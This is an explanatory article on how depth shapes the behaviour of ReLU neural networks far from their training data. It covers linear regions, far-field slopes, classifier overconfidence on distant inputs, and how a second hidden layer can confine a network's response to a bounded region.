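# How network depth affects extrapolation far from training data in ReLU networks

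## What do depth and extrapolation mean in a ReLU network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs roughly match a set of known examples, the training data. A ReLU network uses only weighted sums and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative values with zero. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at edges, which makes the network easier to analyse than most other kinds.

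Extrapolation means predicting at inputs outside the region that the training data cover. If every house in the data measures between 50 and 200 square metres, estimating the price of a 2,000-square-metre house is extrapolation. Neural networks have a reputation for extrapolating poorly, and *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) still treats this as a fundamental limitation of current networks. Adding layers is one of the simplest ways to change a network, and researchers credit depth with much of the success of deep learning, but it is less clear whether depth helps far from the training data.

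### Units, layers and how to count them

The basic component is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active at an input if z is positive there; otherwise it outputs zero and is off.

A hidden layer is a row of units that all read the same numbers. The first hidden layer reads the network's input, each later one reads the outputs of the layer before it, and a last weighted sum, without a ReLU, gives the network's output. Width is the number of units in a hidden layer. Depth is the number of hidden layers. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, write a network with k hidden layers as

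f = Tₖ₊₁ ∘ σ ∘ Tₖ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₁

Here each T is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), though in their version the last T has no constant. The function σ applies ReLU to every coordinate, and the maps act from right to left.

Without σ, depth would be pointless because any composition of affine maps is itself an affine map. For two layers, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Papers define depth differently, so it is easy to miscount by one layer. Arora and colleagues call a network with k hidden layers "(k+1)-layer" and set its depth at k+1. The theorems in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) concern "two-layer" networks, which have one hidden layer. "Shallow" also varies in meaning. In *Shallow Networks and Shallow Learning* it means a network with no hidden units, while in the lecture slides *Lecture 8* (Münchmeyer and Shiu, 2024) it means one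 hidden layer. Below, depth always means the number of hidden layers, converted from other conventions where necessary.

### One input and three units

Münchmeyer and Shiu teach the subject with a network of one input and three ReLU units, which they take from Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*. Here is such a network with simple weights:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + c·ReLU(x − 3)

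We don't need to choose a value for the weight c yet. Suppose the training data are three points on the curve y = x², (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), so the training region is the interval from 0 to 2.

Each unit switches on at one point, its crease. (With two inputs, the crease of a unit in the first hidden layer is a line across the plane.) The creases here are at 0, 1 and 3, and they divide the line into four linear regions. Within a linear region, the same units are active throughout and the network is a single affine map. Left of 0, every unit is off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x. Between 1 and 3, the second is active too, and f(x) = 3x − 2. Past 3, all three are active and the slope is 3 + c. In each region, the slope is the sum over the active units of incoming weight times outgoing weight.

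Inside the training interval, the fit is decent. The network passes through all three data points and stays within 0.25 of x². Outside the interval, the error grows quickly. The network outputs 0 at x = −10 and 28 at x = 10 (with c = 0), while x² is 100 at both points.

The value of c makes no difference to the fit, because the third unit is off at every training input. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the training error. For c that direction does not exist: the derivative of the error with respect to c is zero, as are the derivatives for the third unit's own weight and bias. So c keeps whatever random value it had at the start. With c = 5 the output at x = 10 is 63. With c = −3 the output stays at 7 for good once x passes 3. (A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, would pull c towards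 zero, but then the penalty has settled the matter and the data still have not.)

The data do have some hold on the outside, through weights that matter on both sides of the edge. Between 2 and 3 the network continues with slope 3 because the first two units, which produce that slope inside the interval, remain active beyond it. The hold can also reach across to the other side. Take a second network,

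g(x) = −5 + 3·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) + c·ReLU(x − 3)

For the same c, g agrees with f at every x from 0 upwards, but its second unit is active to the left of 1 instead of the right. Left of −1, only that unit is active, and the slope is −2. To fit the data, g needs a slope of 1 just left of x = 1 and a slope of 3 just right of it. Only the second unit switches there, so it must contribute 1 − 3 = −2 wherever it is active, however far left. Münchmeyer and Shiu's general rule for three units is that only three of the four slopes are independent, and the fourth is either zero or a sum of slopes from the other regions. In f the leftmost slope is zero, and in g the slope between −1 and 1 is the sum of two others, −2 and 3.

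| x | Target x² | f with c = 0 | f with c = 5 | g with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 63 | 28 |

Nothing in the three data points favours one of these networks over another.

As a single input increases, a unit in the first hidden layer switches at most once, but a unit in the second can switch more often because its input can already have bends. For example, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) rises to 1 at x = 1, then falls. A second-layer unit that takes this as input with a bias of −0.5 switches on at x = 0.5 and off at x = 1.5, so one unit adds two creases. Because this effect compounds across layers, Arora and colleagues can construct functions of one input with wᵏ linear pieces from k hidden layers of w units each. Five layers of four units, 20 units in all, can give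 1,024 pieces, for which a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units. Only the first and last pieces extend beyond all the creases, and a one-input network has exactly two such pieces at any depth.

### Scores, confidence and decision boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to a class. The network computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that sum to 1, giving class i the probability exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all classes. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, which happens where the top two scores tie. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, describes a trained image classifier as a partition of its domain, with one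 class for each part.

Suppose the network f, with c = 0, gives the score for "red", and the score for "blue" is 2 everywhere. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the probability of red is 1/(1 + exp(2 − f(x))). The scores tie where 3x − 2 = 2, so the only decision boundary is at x = 4/3. Within the training interval, the confidences are moderate (73% for blue at x = 1 and 88% for red at x = 2).

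At x = 10, which is 8 units from the nearest training input, the red score is 28 and the probability of blue is about five in a trillion. At x = −10, every unit is off and the scores are 0 and 2, so the classifier predicts blue with 88% confidence. Its confidence is still 88% at x = −1,000,000. Confidence can therefore approach certainty in one direction and stay constant in another, regardless of how much data is nearby.

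The unconstrained weight also matters here. With c = −5, the red score decreases beyond x = 3 and equals the blue score again at x = 5.5, creating a second decision boundary. The classifier now labels x = 10 blue with 99.99% confidence. Both versions of the classifier give identical probabilities at every training input.

### Representable, learned, correct

Extrapolation provisionally means prediction outside the training region, although researchers define the boundary of that region differently. Warren Sarle, who maintained a long-running FAQ on neural networks, loosely defined interpolation as applying to cases more or less surrounded by nearby training cases, and extrapolation as applying to all other cases.

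Claims about depth and extrapolation often conflate which functions a network of a given depth can represent, which of those functions training selects, and whether the selected function's predictions are correct far from the training data.

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights produces it, whether or not training would find that setting. For example, two units in one hidden layer can represent the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x at any distance from zero. Arora and colleagues prove that ReLU networks represent only continuous piecewise linear functions, so no depth is enough to represent x² over the whole real line. They also prove that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, are enough to represent any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs. With one input, one hidden layer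 is enough, so extra depth can reduce the number of units needed but cannot add new functions. With two inputs, the bound is two hidden layers.

Yousefzadeh points out that the training loss of a large network has infinitely many minimisers, of which only a small subset generalise well. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours some solutions over others, which limits what the network does outside the training data.

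Experiments on the identity function show that a network can fail to learn a function it is able to represent. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks with various activation functions on numbers between −5 and 5, tested them on numbers between −20 and 20, and averaged each result over 100 models. Many of the networks could in principle represent the identity, but their errors grew steeply on both sides of the training range.

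Other results look more favourable. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well over a wide range of depths, widths and learning rates, as long as the training data cover all directions from the origin, as the numbers from −5 to 5 do. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also reports good extrapolation of linear functions by ReLU networks. How error is measured may explain part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues measured percentage error, which stays at 2% for a network with an outer slope of 1.02 instead of 1, even though the network is off by 0.4 at x = 20 and by 20 at x = 1,000. The 2018 experiment also covered activation functions far from linear, such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh, and those failed consistently.

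Whether an extrapolation is correct depends on the target as much as on the network. If the true function is 0 up to x = 0, x from there to x = 1, and 3x − 2 beyond that, the network f with c = 0 extrapolates perfectly. If the true function is x², the same network is off by 72 at x = 10. The three training points are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which function is the target by inspecting the network or its data, and have to make an assumption about it.

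Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 reports, by Barnard and Wessels and by Haley and Soloway, as early demonstrations that feedforward networks (networks without loops, like all those above) extrapolate poorly when they learn simple polynomials. Haley and Soloway's title, "Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks", fits that summary, but the abstract of Barnard and Wessels's *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* fits it less well. Other researchers had found that networks behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels attributed this to a mismatch between application and technique, since some applications require extrapolation as well as interpolation, rather than to a defect of the networks. They also presented simulations in which networks did well on suitable tasks.

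Neither report is good evidence about ReLU networks, because networks of that period commonly used step functions, sigmoids or tanh, and ReLU became the usual choice only later. The choice of activation function matters most far from the training data. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) says that outside the training range, tanh networks tend towards a constant, while ReLU networks go to plus or minus infinity. The claim about ReLU is a little too strong, since f is flat to the left of 0 and, with c = −3, also to the right of 3. However, a ReLU network cannot keep curving indefinitely as it moves away from the training range.

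## What does every ReLU network do far from its data, whatever its depth?

A ray from the origin consists of the points tu, where u is a fixed direction and t grows from 0. Along every ray, the output of a ReLU network of any depth eventually becomes a straight line in t. The weights alone determine the slope of that line. In a classifier, the slopes nearly always drive the probability of one class towards 1.

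### Biases fade with distance

For any positive t,

ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z)

because multiplying a number by t does not change its sign. If z was negative, both sides are zero, and if z was positive, both sides are tz. Weighted sums without a bias scale the same way, since W(tx) = t(Wx). So in a network with no biases, doubling the input doubles every sum in the first hidden layer, hence every output of that layer, hence every sum in the next, and finally the output of the network. Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) gives this argument for any depth and width, and adds that a network whose biases start at zero has to change them during training to learn almost any interesting target. The property is special to ReLU and its close relatives. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural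 Networks* (2023) proves that only activation functions made of two straight pieces meeting at zero produce it.

Now put the biases back and feed in the point tu. In the first hidden layer, the factor t comes out in front:

ReLU(W₁(tu) + b₁) = t·ReLU(W₁u + b₁/t)

The next layer multiplies this by W₂, adds b₂ and applies ReLU, and t comes out again:

t·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁u + b₁/t) + b₂/t)

The same step works in every later layer. At the output, f(tu)/t is therefore exactly what the network would return at u if someone had divided every bias by t. As t grows, those shrunken biases go to zero, and the output changes continuously with them, so

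f(tu)/t → f∞(u)

where f∞ is the same network with all biases set to zero. This limit is the far-field function.

The one-input network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + c·ReLU(x − 3) has the far-field function (3 + c)·ReLU(x). With c = 0, f(x)/x is 2.8 at x = 10, 2.98 at 100 and 2.998 at 1,000, approaching 3. With c = −3, the slopes cancel beyond x = 3, so the output stays at 7 and the far-field function is zero.

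In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) checked the same sum of slopes on a trained network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that approaches it for large positive and negative inputs, and trained the network on x² between −3 and 3. The slopes of the 34 units with a positive input weight add up to 5.50, and those of the 30 with a negative one add up to −5.93. The output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the target at both points is 40,000. Dividing the outputs by 200 gives 5.5 and 5.9, which match the sizes of the two sums, so the biases contribute almost nothing at that distance.

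### How far is far?

The limit alone doesn't determine how large t has to be. For that we need to know how much the biases can change the output, which we can bound layer by layer. We run the same input x through the network twice, once with biases and once without. If the two versions differ by at most D after some layer, the next matrix W stretches that difference to at most ‖W‖·D, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. The next bias b adds at most its length, |b|. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the new difference is at most ‖W‖·D + |b|.

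Starting from D = 0 at the input and repeating this for k hidden layers and the output gives

|f(x) − f∞(x)| ≤ C

C = |bₖ₊₁| + ‖Wₖ₊₁‖·|bₖ| + ‖Wₖ₊₁‖·‖Wₖ‖·|bₖ₋₁| + … + ‖Wₖ₊₁‖···‖W₂‖·|b₁|

Each term is the size of one layer's bias times the norms of all later layers. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to show that if a network computes a positively homogeneous function, deleting its biases doesn't change the function. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, give the closed formula and extend it to networks that also take maxima. They call the limit the recession function, a name from convex analysis, and prove that it stays the same if the path starts at a point x₀ other than the origin.

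C does not depend on x. The gap between f and f∞ therefore need not shrink with distance, but it stops mattering because the output grows while the gap stays bounded. Dividing by t gives |f(tu)/t − f∞(u)| ≤ C/t. The gap falls below a fraction δ of the far-field value once

t ≥ C / (δ·|f∞(u)|)

For f with c = 0, the bias vector is (0, −1, −3) and the output weights are (1, 2, 0), so C = √10·√5, or about 7.1. The actual gap between f and f∞ is never more than 2. To the right, where f∞ has slope 3, the bound guarantees 1% accuracy from x = 236 onwards, but the network reaches it at x = 67. The far field dominates only at larger distances when the biases are large or the far-field slope is small. If f∞(u) is zero, it never dominates, and the output stays within C of zero at every distance.

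Depth affects the bound through the products. If every bias vector has length b and every matrix stretches vectors by at most L, then C = b(1 + L + … + Lᵏ). For ten hidden layers, C is 11b if L = 1, 2,047b if L = 2 and less than 2b if L = ½. Stretches above 1 are realistic. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses random weight matrices that stretch vectors by at most 3 with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as width increases. At a stretch of 3, nine further layers could amplify the first hidden layer's biases by a factor of 3⁹ = 19,683.

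The far field of a deep network does not necessarily begin further out than that of a shallow one, because the same matrices that increase C also amplify f∞. With L = 2 and ten hidden layers, f∞ can reach 2,048 for a direction u of length 1, against a C of 2,047b, and the ratio of the two is about what a single layer gives. The bound does imply that, at any depth, the contribution of the biases cannot keep up with a growing output forever.

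Ebrahim and colleagues used the far-field function f∞ to study a trained network with 18,273 parameters that scores how badly a medical risk model fits its data. They wanted to know whether the score would grow as a given kind of misfit became more visible. The sign of f∞ in that direction determines the answer, and one pass through the network with its biases removed computes f∞. In five directions, this value matched the slope they measured between t = 2,000 and t = 4,000 to within 0.0000035. The slope was also positive in all 250,000 random directions they drew, but a deliberate search then found a direction with slope −0.281. Even a large random sample of directions can therefore miss the ones where a network behaves differently.

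### Every ray ends in a single linear region

So far f(tu) only approaches a straight line in proportion. In fact it becomes exactly straight at some finite distance. On the ray, a unit in the first hidden layer computes t(w·u) + b, where w holds its weights. This changes sign at most once, at t = −b/(w·u). Past the last of these switches, every output of the first hidden layer is a constant plus a multiple of t. Each unit in the second hidden layer then computes a sum of the same form, and from there on it too can switch at most once more. The argument repeats layer by layer. There are finitely many units, so there is a last switch at some distance T, and beyond it

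f(tu) = t·f∞(u) + r

for some constant r no larger than C. The ray has entered the linear region that it will never leave.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use geometry to reach the same result. A network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left, so it must eventually stay in one of them. Their version also covers convolutional layers, shortcut connections and pooling.

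Depth gives a unit more chances to switch before T, but T stays finite. Rocha and colleagues make the more general point that extra layers divide the region near the data into smaller pieces, while the outermost pieces remain unbounded at any depth.

The distance T can be very different from the distance at which the far field starts to dominate. If we add a fourth unit, ReLU(0.001x − 1), to the network f with c = 0, that unit switches on at x = 1,000, so the network is not exactly straight until then. But the slope only changes from 3 to 3.001 at that point.

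### Why confidence tends to 1

All the class scores of a ReLU classifier share the same linear regions. In region l, we can write the scores as V^l x + a^l, where the matrix V^l has one row per class. Hein and colleagues prove that if V^l has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x, the probability the classifier gives to some class at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α goes to infinity.

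The proof takes a few lines. Follow the ray through x until it reaches its final region, and drop the label l. There, class i has the score

sᵢ(αx) = α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ

where vᵢ is its row. Let k be the class for which vᵢ·x is largest. If no other class ties with it, then for every rival i the difference

sᵢ(αx) − sₖ(αx) = α(vᵢ·x − vₖ·x) + (aᵢ − aₖ)

has a negative number multiplying α, and goes to minus infinity. The softmax probability of class k is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(sᵢ − sₖ) over the rivals. Every term in that sum goes to zero, so the probability goes to 1.

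Two classes i and j tie at x only if (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x = 0. Since the rows differ, the solutions form a flat slice one dimension lower than the input space. There are finitely many such slices, and together they have zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every". The proof uses only the region where the ray ends, so it still holds if rows are identical in an inner region.

None of this depends on the number of layers. The products vᵢ·x are the far-field functions of the class scores, so far enough out in a given direction, the network predicts the class with the largest product.

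Confidence also approaches 100% quickly, because softmax is exponential. With ten classes, a top logit that leads every other by 9.1 is enough for 99.9% confidence, and each further 6.9 of lead cuts the probability left for the other classes by a factor of 1,000. The lead grows in proportion to distance.

### The diamond

A small classifier with two inputs shows the whole effect. Its score for the class "inside" is a new function g,

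g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|

and its score for "outside" is always 0. One hidden layer of four ReLU units is enough to build g, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and likewise for x₂. The score is positive inside a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and negative outside it. The probability of "inside" is 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

| Input | g | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
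| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | inside | 66.8% |
| (10, 0) | −9 | outside | 99.988% |
| (100, 0) | −99 | outside | short of 100% by a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ |

Inside the diamond, the classifier's confidence peaks at 73% at the centre, where g is 1. At (2, 0), one unit beyond the corner, g is −1 and the classifier is already 73% confident that the point is outside. Its confidence keeps rising farther from the diamond.

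The creases are the two axes, so the linear regions are the four quadrants, and the theorem's condition holds in each. In the upper right quadrant, for example, the rows are (−1, −1) for "inside" and (0, 0) for "outside". The only bias is the leading 1, so the far-field function is −|x₁| − |x₂|, which differs from g by exactly 1 everywhere. That difference is a tenth of the far-field score's magnitude at (10, 0) and a hundredth at (100, 0).

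Temperature scaling, a common way to make a classifier less confident, divides all scores by a constant before the softmax. Hein and colleagues point out that it can't remove the overconfidence far from the data. If we divide g by 10, the confidence at (100, 0) is still 99.995%. Dividing the scores by 10 moves the overconfidence roughly ten times further out.

### What Hein and colleagues measured

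The 2018 experiments that accompanied the theorem used image classifiers typical of the time. The team trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, on handwritten digits (MNIST). They trained a separate ResNet, a network with shortcuts between layers, on house numbers (SVHN), on photographs sorted into 10 classes (CIFAR-10), and on photographs sorted into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They then recorded each network's average confidence on ordinary test images and on blurred random noise.

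To test the theorem directly, they multiplied all pixel values in 10,000 unblurred noise images by a growing factor α and recorded the smallest α at which confidence reached 99.9%.

| Training images | Network | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Median α for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
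| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

The scaling test came out as the theorem predicts: Hein and colleagues report that some multiple always produced the required confidence. It also shows that "far" need not be very far. A noise image only one and a half times too bright was typically enough for the digit classifier. (The training method they proposed as a remedy did not abolish the effect either.)

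The noise column is a different kind of evidence. Its images are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source than the training data, but their pixel values still lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is about unlimited distance, and the paper acknowledges that it does not directly apply within a bounded range like this.

They tried to connect the two by clipping the scaled noise to the range from 0 to 1, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. But at the median scaling factor for SVHN, 28.1, clipping sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the classifier receives an almost blank white image. High confidence on such an image is a real failure, but distance from the training data hardly explains it.

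We can't infer anything about the effect of depth from these numbers, because LeNet and the ResNets differ in design and training data as well as depth. The ResNet medians alone range from 8.1 to 28.1.

### When the outer slopes coincide

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the confidence of any softmax classifier can approach 1 only if the score of one class exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit. In a ReLU network, the difference between two scores along a ray is eventually linear in t, so it either grows without limit or stays constant. If one class's score has the largest slope, confidence tends to 1. If several classes tie for the largest slope, the probabilities of the other classes tend to 0 and those of the tied classes tend to the softmax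 of their constants aᵢ, so confidence levels off below 1.

The red and blue classifier from the one-input example does this to the left of 0, where the scores are constant at 0 and 2 and the confidence stays at 88%. The constants can also be far apart. With c = −3, the red score levels off at 7 on the right while the blue score stays at 2, so the confidence levels off at 99.3%. When the condition fails, then, the confidence does not approach 100%, but it can still be very high for a prediction that no data support.

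The shared slope doesn't have to be zero. If the diamond's "outside" score were −|x₁| − |x₂| instead of 0, both scores would fall without limit, but their difference would be 1 everywhere and the confidence would be 73% at any distance. If "outside" scored −|x₁|, the difference would be 1 − |x₂|, and the confidence would also stay at 73% along the ray through (1, 0). But the rows in each quadrant would still differ, so this ray belongs to the theorem's zero-volume set of exceptions. On the slightly tilted ray through (1, 0.01), the difference at t = 1,000 is −9 and the confidence is 99.99%.

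How often does training produce a real failure? Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak, and find it hardly imaginable that an ordinarily trained network would violate it unless its output were constant anyway. For wide networks with one hidden layer, a rough count supports them as far as switched-off units are concerned. With random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, each of 64 units is off in the far field of a given direction with probability ½, and all of them at once with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. Narrow networks with a single input are another matter. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on x² with widths from 4 to 128, and one of them ended up with only positive input weights, so that its output went flat on the left. (A network can also be built so that its output levels off in every direction.)

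The condition needs more care when only some inputs grow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The date moves ever further from the training period, while the scan stays within its usual range. They observe that the fixed inputs add a constant to each sum in the first hidden layer, like extra bias, and conclude that confidence still tends to 1 under the same condition.

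That claim is slightly too strong, because the rows have to differ in the columns that belong to the growing inputs. A classifier that doesn't use the date can have different rows for every class, and its confidence will still not change however many years pass.

With that correction the argument holds, and it applies the theorem to a more practical case than scaled noise images. Hoffmann and Klein trained on records from 2005 to 2008 and tested on 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025. They report that the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond a patient's recorded history.

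## What can a second hidden layer do at a distance that one cannot?

Far enough along any ray, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line. The slope of that line can be zero, and depth affects where this can happen. With two or more inputs, the output of a network with one hidden layer cannot vary within a bounded region and stay constant everywhere else, but a network with two hidden layers can do this with five units.

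### First-layer units stay active

A first-layer unit whose weights w are not all zero is active on a half-space, the region on one side of its crease. The crease is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a hyperplane in general.

At distance t from the origin in direction u, a first-layer unit's weighted sum is t(w·u) + b. If w·u is positive, the unit is active beyond some distance, and its output grows without limit at rate w·u. If w·u is negative, the unit is off beyond some distance. Reversing the direction flips the sign of w·u, so far from the origin each first-layer unit is active in one of any two opposite directions and off in the other, unless they run parallel to its crease. For example, if 20 of 64 first-layer units are active far out along u, and no unit's crease is parallel to u, the other 44 are active far out along −u.

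Later layers can't change this, because the first layer receives the input directly. High activations therefore persist in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network at any depth, and depth can only affect how later layers transform them.

Large activations need not produce a large output, because they can cancel. The tent function

T(x₁) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − 1)

rises from 0 at x₁ = −1 to 1 at x₁ = 0, falls back to 0 at x₁ = 1 and stays there. At x₁ = 100, the three units output 101, 100 and 99, and the weighted sum is 101 − 200 + 99 = 0.

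With one input, a single hidden layer can confine its response to an interval. If we add a second input x₂ with zero weight in every unit, the same tent becomes an endless ridge, with height 1 at both the origin and (0, 1,000,000). Adding a second tent in x₂ still does not confine the response. The sum T(x₁) + T(x₂) reaches 2 at the origin, but its four arms along the axes stay at height 1 at any distance. With 100 tents at different angles, the peak is 100, but each ridge still extends forever at 1% of that height.

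### Why a ridge cannot end

No choice of weights avoids this problem. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer and at least two inputs,

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

is constant outside some bounded set B. Then it is constant everywhere, as the following argument shows.

Choose one crease H and collect all the units that share it. (Units with zero weights have no crease and only add a constant.) Let v be a vector of length 1 at right angles to H, and cross H in the direction of v. Some of the collected units switch on, and each of them adds aᵢwᵢ to the slope of the network. Since their weights point along v, that is aᵢ|wᵢ|v. The others switch off and take aᵢwᵢ away, but their weights point against v, so this also adds aᵢ|wᵢ|v. In total the slope changes by J·v, where

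J = Σ aᵢ|wᵢ|, summed over the units on H

J doesn't depend on x. The slope change is therefore the same all along the crease.

H extends to infinity, and only finitely many other creases cross it, each in a point (with two inputs) or a slice of lower dimension than H (with more). So H contains a point well outside B that lies on no other crease. The network is constant around that point, so its slope is zero on both sides of H, and J must be zero. The slope therefore does not change anywhere on H, including inside B.

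The same reasoning applies to every crease, so the slope never changes and the network is a single affine map. An affine map that is constant outside a bounded set has slope zero, so f is constant. The argument fails when the network has only one input, because a crease is then a single point, which can lie inside B.

If a one-hidden-layer network has two or more inputs, any change to the function it computes near its training data also changes that function at arbitrarily large distances. If two such networks agree everywhere outside a bounded set, their difference is zero outside that set. This difference is also a one-hidden-layer network, with the units of both side by side, so by the argument above it is zero inside the set as well. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

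### Functions that fade instead of stopping

A response might fade with distance without ever becoming exactly constant, like the bell curve exp(−|x|²). This function belongs to Lᵖ(ℝⁿ), the space of functions f of n inputs for which the integral of |f|ᵖ over all of ℝⁿ is finite, for some p ≥ 1. In *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains*, Wang and Qu (2020) prove that for n ≥ 2, a ReLU network with one hidden layer expresses no function in this space except zero. The same holds for the sigmoid, softplus, ELU and leaky ReLU activation functions.

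For ReLU, this follows from the crease argument with one extra step. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each unbounded one has infinite volume. An affine function on such a region has a finite integral only if it is zero there. A ReLU network of any depth in Lᵖ(ℝⁿ) is therefore exactly zero outside a bounded set. Networks with the smooth activation functions have no linear regions, so Wang and Qu need a longer proof that compares limits along neighbouring rays.

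They also ask what happens if only some inputs can occur.

| Where the inputs can lie | What one hidden layer can do in Lᵖ |
|---|---|
| On a line | approximate every function |
| In a strip (one unbounded input, the others within fixed limits) | approximate every function, for p ≥ 2 |
| In a wedge with an angle below 180° | express some nonzero functions, but Wang and Qu left open how many it can approximate |
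| In a half-plane or the whole plane | express only zero |

The pattern depends on whether the part of a straight crease inside the set of possible inputs can have finite length. A line that enters a half-plane stays in it forever in at least one direction, so the crease argument still works there. But a line can cut off the tip of a wedge, leaving only a finite segment inside. For example, if neither input can be negative, as with prices or ages, the single unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is nonzero only in a small triangle at the origin. Wang and Qu give a similar example built from a tent function, but the signs of its shifts must be reversed because the function as printed is zero throughout their wedge.

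Hoffmann and Klein's disease model is an example of the strip, because only the date grows. In this case, a network with one hidden layer can produce a response that fades. Once two inputs can grow, the full limitation applies again, however many others stay bounded.

With a second hidden layer the restriction disappears. Wang and Qu prove that ReLU networks with two hidden layers (their "depth 3") can approximate every function in Lᵖ(ℝⁿ) as closely as desired, for any number of inputs. The proof needs just one bump that is zero outside a box. Let G be the tent moved to the interval from 0 to 2, so that G(1) = 1. For two inputs, the bump is

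F(x₁, x₂) = G(G(x₁) + G(x₂) − 1)

Outside the square where both inputs are between 0 and 2, at least one inner tent is 0 and the other is at most 1. Their sum minus 1 is at most 0, so F is 0. At (1, 1), F is 1. For n inputs, Wang and Qu add n tents and subtract n − 1, which takes 3n units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. Park and Sandberg proved in 1991 that sums of shifted and rescaled copies of such a bump approximate every function in Lᵖ. All the copies fit side by side in the same two hidden layers.

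Arora and colleagues' bound of ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, which is ten for 1,000 inputs, is for exact representation, whereas two layers are enough for approximation in the Lᵖ sense. *Shallow ReLU neural networks and finite elements* (Jin, 2024) shows that two hidden layers can represent even discontinuous piecewise linear functions of the kind engineers use in finite element methods, but only in a weak sense. Jin uses this weak representation to study Lᵖ approximation.

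These theorems do not guarantee correct extrapolation in general. A function in Lᵖ(ℝⁿ) has to decay far from the origin, so the theorems do not cover targets that keep growing, such as x₁ + x₂ or x₁².

### The diamond with a cap

Passing the diamond score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| through one more ReLU gives

h(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

This function is a pyramid with height 1 at the origin, and it is exactly zero outside the diamond. The network that computes it has two hidden layers, with four units in the first and one in the second.

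At (100, 0), one first-layer unit outputs 100. That value enters the fifth unit with weight −1, so the fifth unit's sum is 1 − 100 = −99, and it is off. The second layer stays off because the first-layer activations keep growing with distance.

The crease argument fails here because the fifth unit's crease is the edge of the diamond, a closed loop instead of an endless line. The creases of the first-layer units are the two axes, which still run to infinity. But the slope changes across them only where the fifth unit is active, so a slope change no longer has to be the same all along a crease.

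Let the score for "inside" be 10h and the score for "outside" be 0. At the origin, the classifier predicts "inside" with 99.995% confidence. Outside the diamond, both scores are 0, so each class has probability 50% at any distance. The high-confidence theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply because the two classes have identical, all-zero rows in the outer region.

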